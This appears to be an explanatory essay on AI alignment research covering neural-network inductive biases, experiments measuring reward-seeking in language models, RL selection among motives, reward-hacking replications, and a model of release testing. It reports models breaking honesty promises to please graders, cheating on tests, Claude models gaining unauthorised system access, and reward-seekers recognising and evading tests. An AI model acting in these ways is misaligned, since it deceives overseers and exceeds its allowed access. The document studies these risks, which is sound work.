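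Those networks were untrained, so in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler?* (2021), Chris Mingard and colleagues tested whether training keeps the bias. On small classification problems, they compared how often SGD found a particular function with an estimate of how often random weights would produce it, counting only weights that fit the training data. The two probabilities were closely correlated over many orders of magnitude. So for problems like these, counting weights rather than functions, as Evan Hubinger proposed, approximates what training does fairly well.

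In 2025, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose extended this idea to larger networks. They estimated the volume of the region of weight settings around a trained network that behave much as it does. If random weights would land in this region with probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>, we can say the network contains about n bits of information. As a language model trained, its region shrank, so its information content rose. Networks that did well on new examples were in larger regions than networks that did badly, which would help explain why training seldom finds the bad ones. The faster version of the method often gives only a lower bound on the volume, and both versions measure the region around one network rather than every setting that behaves the same way.

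The architecture in these experiments plays the same role as the programming language in the simplicity prior, because a different architecture gives the same function a different volume. Unlike with the simplicity prior, the question of which "language" to use has a factual answer, because the developer chose one architecture. However, these measurements only separate networks that generalise well from those that generalise badly, so we would need a separate estimate of the volume of schemers.

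The order of training also affects what a system learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of one or more tasks, then tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. A salient feature needn't have a short description, so neither program length nor a count of functions would have predicted this.

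### Which pointer does a model follow?

Developers usually train a language model to predict text first, and then use reinforcement learning (RL) to reward good answers. An automated *grader* scores many of these answers, for example by running tests on the model's code. A model that aims to help its user behaves the same as one that aims for a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

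Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Telling the model what the grader wants wouldn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

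They made two copies of each model and trained each copy on roughly 9,200 documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers code with list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If both copies write code in the style that their own documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader.

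The conflict between grader and user is essential. In early trials without one, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and changed its style. To check the final method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please.

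They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single RL run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

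| Stage of training | Documents say grader rewards completing the task | Documents say grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and by about 68 at the late stage. Training gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

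This is much better evidence about motives than a count of goals, but it has limits. The documents probably made honesty more prominent in general, since at the early stage both sets lowered the rate of broken promises well below its earlier level. Højmark and colleagues restrict their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and a model that thinks about graders when it writes code may not do so in conversation. Their definition also covers two quite different kinds of model, one that pursues a high score for its own sake and one that pursues it to avoid modification or gain influence later, as Carlsmith's schemers do. Both would change their behaviour if their beliefs about the grader changed.

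Moving the coin in some training levels is a remedy for the *CoinRun* agent, but it wouldn't correct a reward-seeker, because the reward moves with the coin. A model that correctly predicts the grader gets full marks on the new examples too, so training doesn't penalise it.

### Why a motive spreads

We can think of RL as selection among motives. A motive becomes more common if it leads to behaviour that earns reward, and its final frequency also depends on its initial frequency. Suppose a model tries to help its user in 20% of its attempts and to please the grader in 10%, and that all of these attempts succeed. The other 70% fail.

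One way to train this model is to keep the successful attempts and teach it to imitate them. The ratio of helping to pleasing the grader then stays at two to one, so the model ends up trying to help in 67% of attempts and to please the grader in 33%. Another way, with the same rewards and starting point, is to give each of the three kinds of attempt one adjustable number that sets its probability, and to follow the gradient of expected reward. The more common motive then gains faster, because it produces more of the rewarded attempts. By the time the model succeeds 99% of the time, it tries to help in about 92.5% of attempts and to please the grader in 6.5%, a ratio of 14 to one. If pleasing the grader had started out twice as common as helping, it would have ended up ahead by the same ratio.

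*Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, suggests that more diverse RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. With enough extra diversity, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out rarer.

A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose that each environment has its own trick for scoring well, that reward-seeking works in all of them, and that it starts with a hundredth of the weight of each trick. Any strategy that earns reward in a training batch gains 1% in weight. After 1,000 batches in one environment, the trick still has 100 times the weight of reward-seeking, because both have grown at the same rate. If the batches are split equally between two environments, each trick gains weight in only 500 batches while reward-seeking gains in all 1,000, so reward-seeking ends up with 1.45 times the weight of either trick. With ten environments, it ends up with 77 times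 the weight of each trick.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of reasoning into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on RL runs. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across environments. These include seeking reward, many ordinary skills, and wanting to do what the user asked, at least where the grader rewards it. The prediction therefore explains how reward-seeking could spread, but doesn't imply that it must beat the intended motive.

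Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training would favour as strongly as possible, and that it has no special advantage over the others. If several motives earn the same reward, which one emerges depends on how common each was at the start and on the details of the optimiser. Redwood adds that these motives are far from certain to arise. Developers can also make the intended motive more competitive, for example through *inoculation prompting*, which means asking during training for something closer to what the grader rewards.

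*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that exploration determines which motives the reward function evaluates at all. In the example of helping and pleasing the grader, a motive that starts at a frequency of zero stays there, however well it would have scored.

### Different procedures, different results

The evidence that reward-seeking rose in o3 comes from one training run, and other runs may not resemble it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its RL training, and did not find the effect. Differences in the models, the amount of RL, the training tasks or the details of the replication could explain this.

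Research on cheating has also given mixed results. Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat in its own coding environments became misaligned in other ways, and that three changes to training prevented this wider misalignment. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with two sizes each of Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. All the models reliably learned to cheat, but wider misalignment appeared only in some models and runs.

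The same behaviour can be more or less stable depending on how a model acquired it. Experiments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gave models flaws to exploit during training. The models often learned to exploit them, and other models could then learn the exploits by imitation. In several cases, the exploits were more persistent in the models that had learned them through RL than in the imitators. A test of behaviour at the end of training wouldn't show this difference.

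Sometimes the random seed alone makes a large difference. For a small project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9 with no criteria. Half the runs used one wording of the reward request and half used another, but results also varied among runs with the same wording. Some models claimed to have feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10".

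This is an extreme case because nothing outside the model determined what earned reward. A normal grader would rule out most of these results, but it may not rule out motives that score equally well. The project also shows how expensive it would be to measure the distribution directly. Developers of the largest models can't afford to repeat a full training run 60 times, and even 60 harmless results would be consistent with a probability of danger as high as about 5%.

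### What a theorem would have to assume

Let A be a complete training procedure, and let P<sub>A</sub> be the probability that it produces a dangerous system. The claim that P<sub>A</sub> is close to 1 for every A is false, because a developer could add a last step that sets all the weights to zero. The claim is also false for procedures that produce highly capable systems, if at least one setting of the weights gives a system that is both capable and safe. A procedure that writes down that setting has a P<sub>A</sub> of 0.

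Nobody knows which setting to write down, so the theorem has to assume limits on what developers know or how well they can search. Marklund and colleagues limit what developers know through the number of bits that a proxy carries. A theorem based on selection would instead need the starting frequency of each motive, the reward that each one earns and a description of the optimiser. It would also need a way to work out from a network's weights how it behaves in situations that never came up in training, since that behaviour determines whether the system is dangerous or safe.

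If someone proved such a theorem for the methods of 2026, developers could respond by changing those methods. They already respond to less formal evidence. In July and August 2026, reports showed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. By the end of August, the company had changed how it contains and monitors its models and was studying how such misalignment arises. A probability estimated from the models in those tests may not apply to their successors.

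Developers also choose which trained systems to release. Suppose that a procedure produces a dangerous system with probability q, that a test catches a share s of the dangerous systems and never rejects a safe one, and that the developers retrain from a new seed until a system passes. The released system is then dangerous with probability

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs).

If q is 10% and the test catches 90% of dangerous systems, this is about 1.1%. But if most of the dangerous systems are reward-seekers that recognise the test and give the expected answers, the test might catch only 10% of them, which leaves the probability at 9.1%. Developers can estimate s by planting a known motive in a model and checking whether the test finds it, as Højmark and colleagues did with their three versions of gpt-oss-120b. The estimate is accurate only if motives that arise by accident are as easy to detect as planted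 ones.
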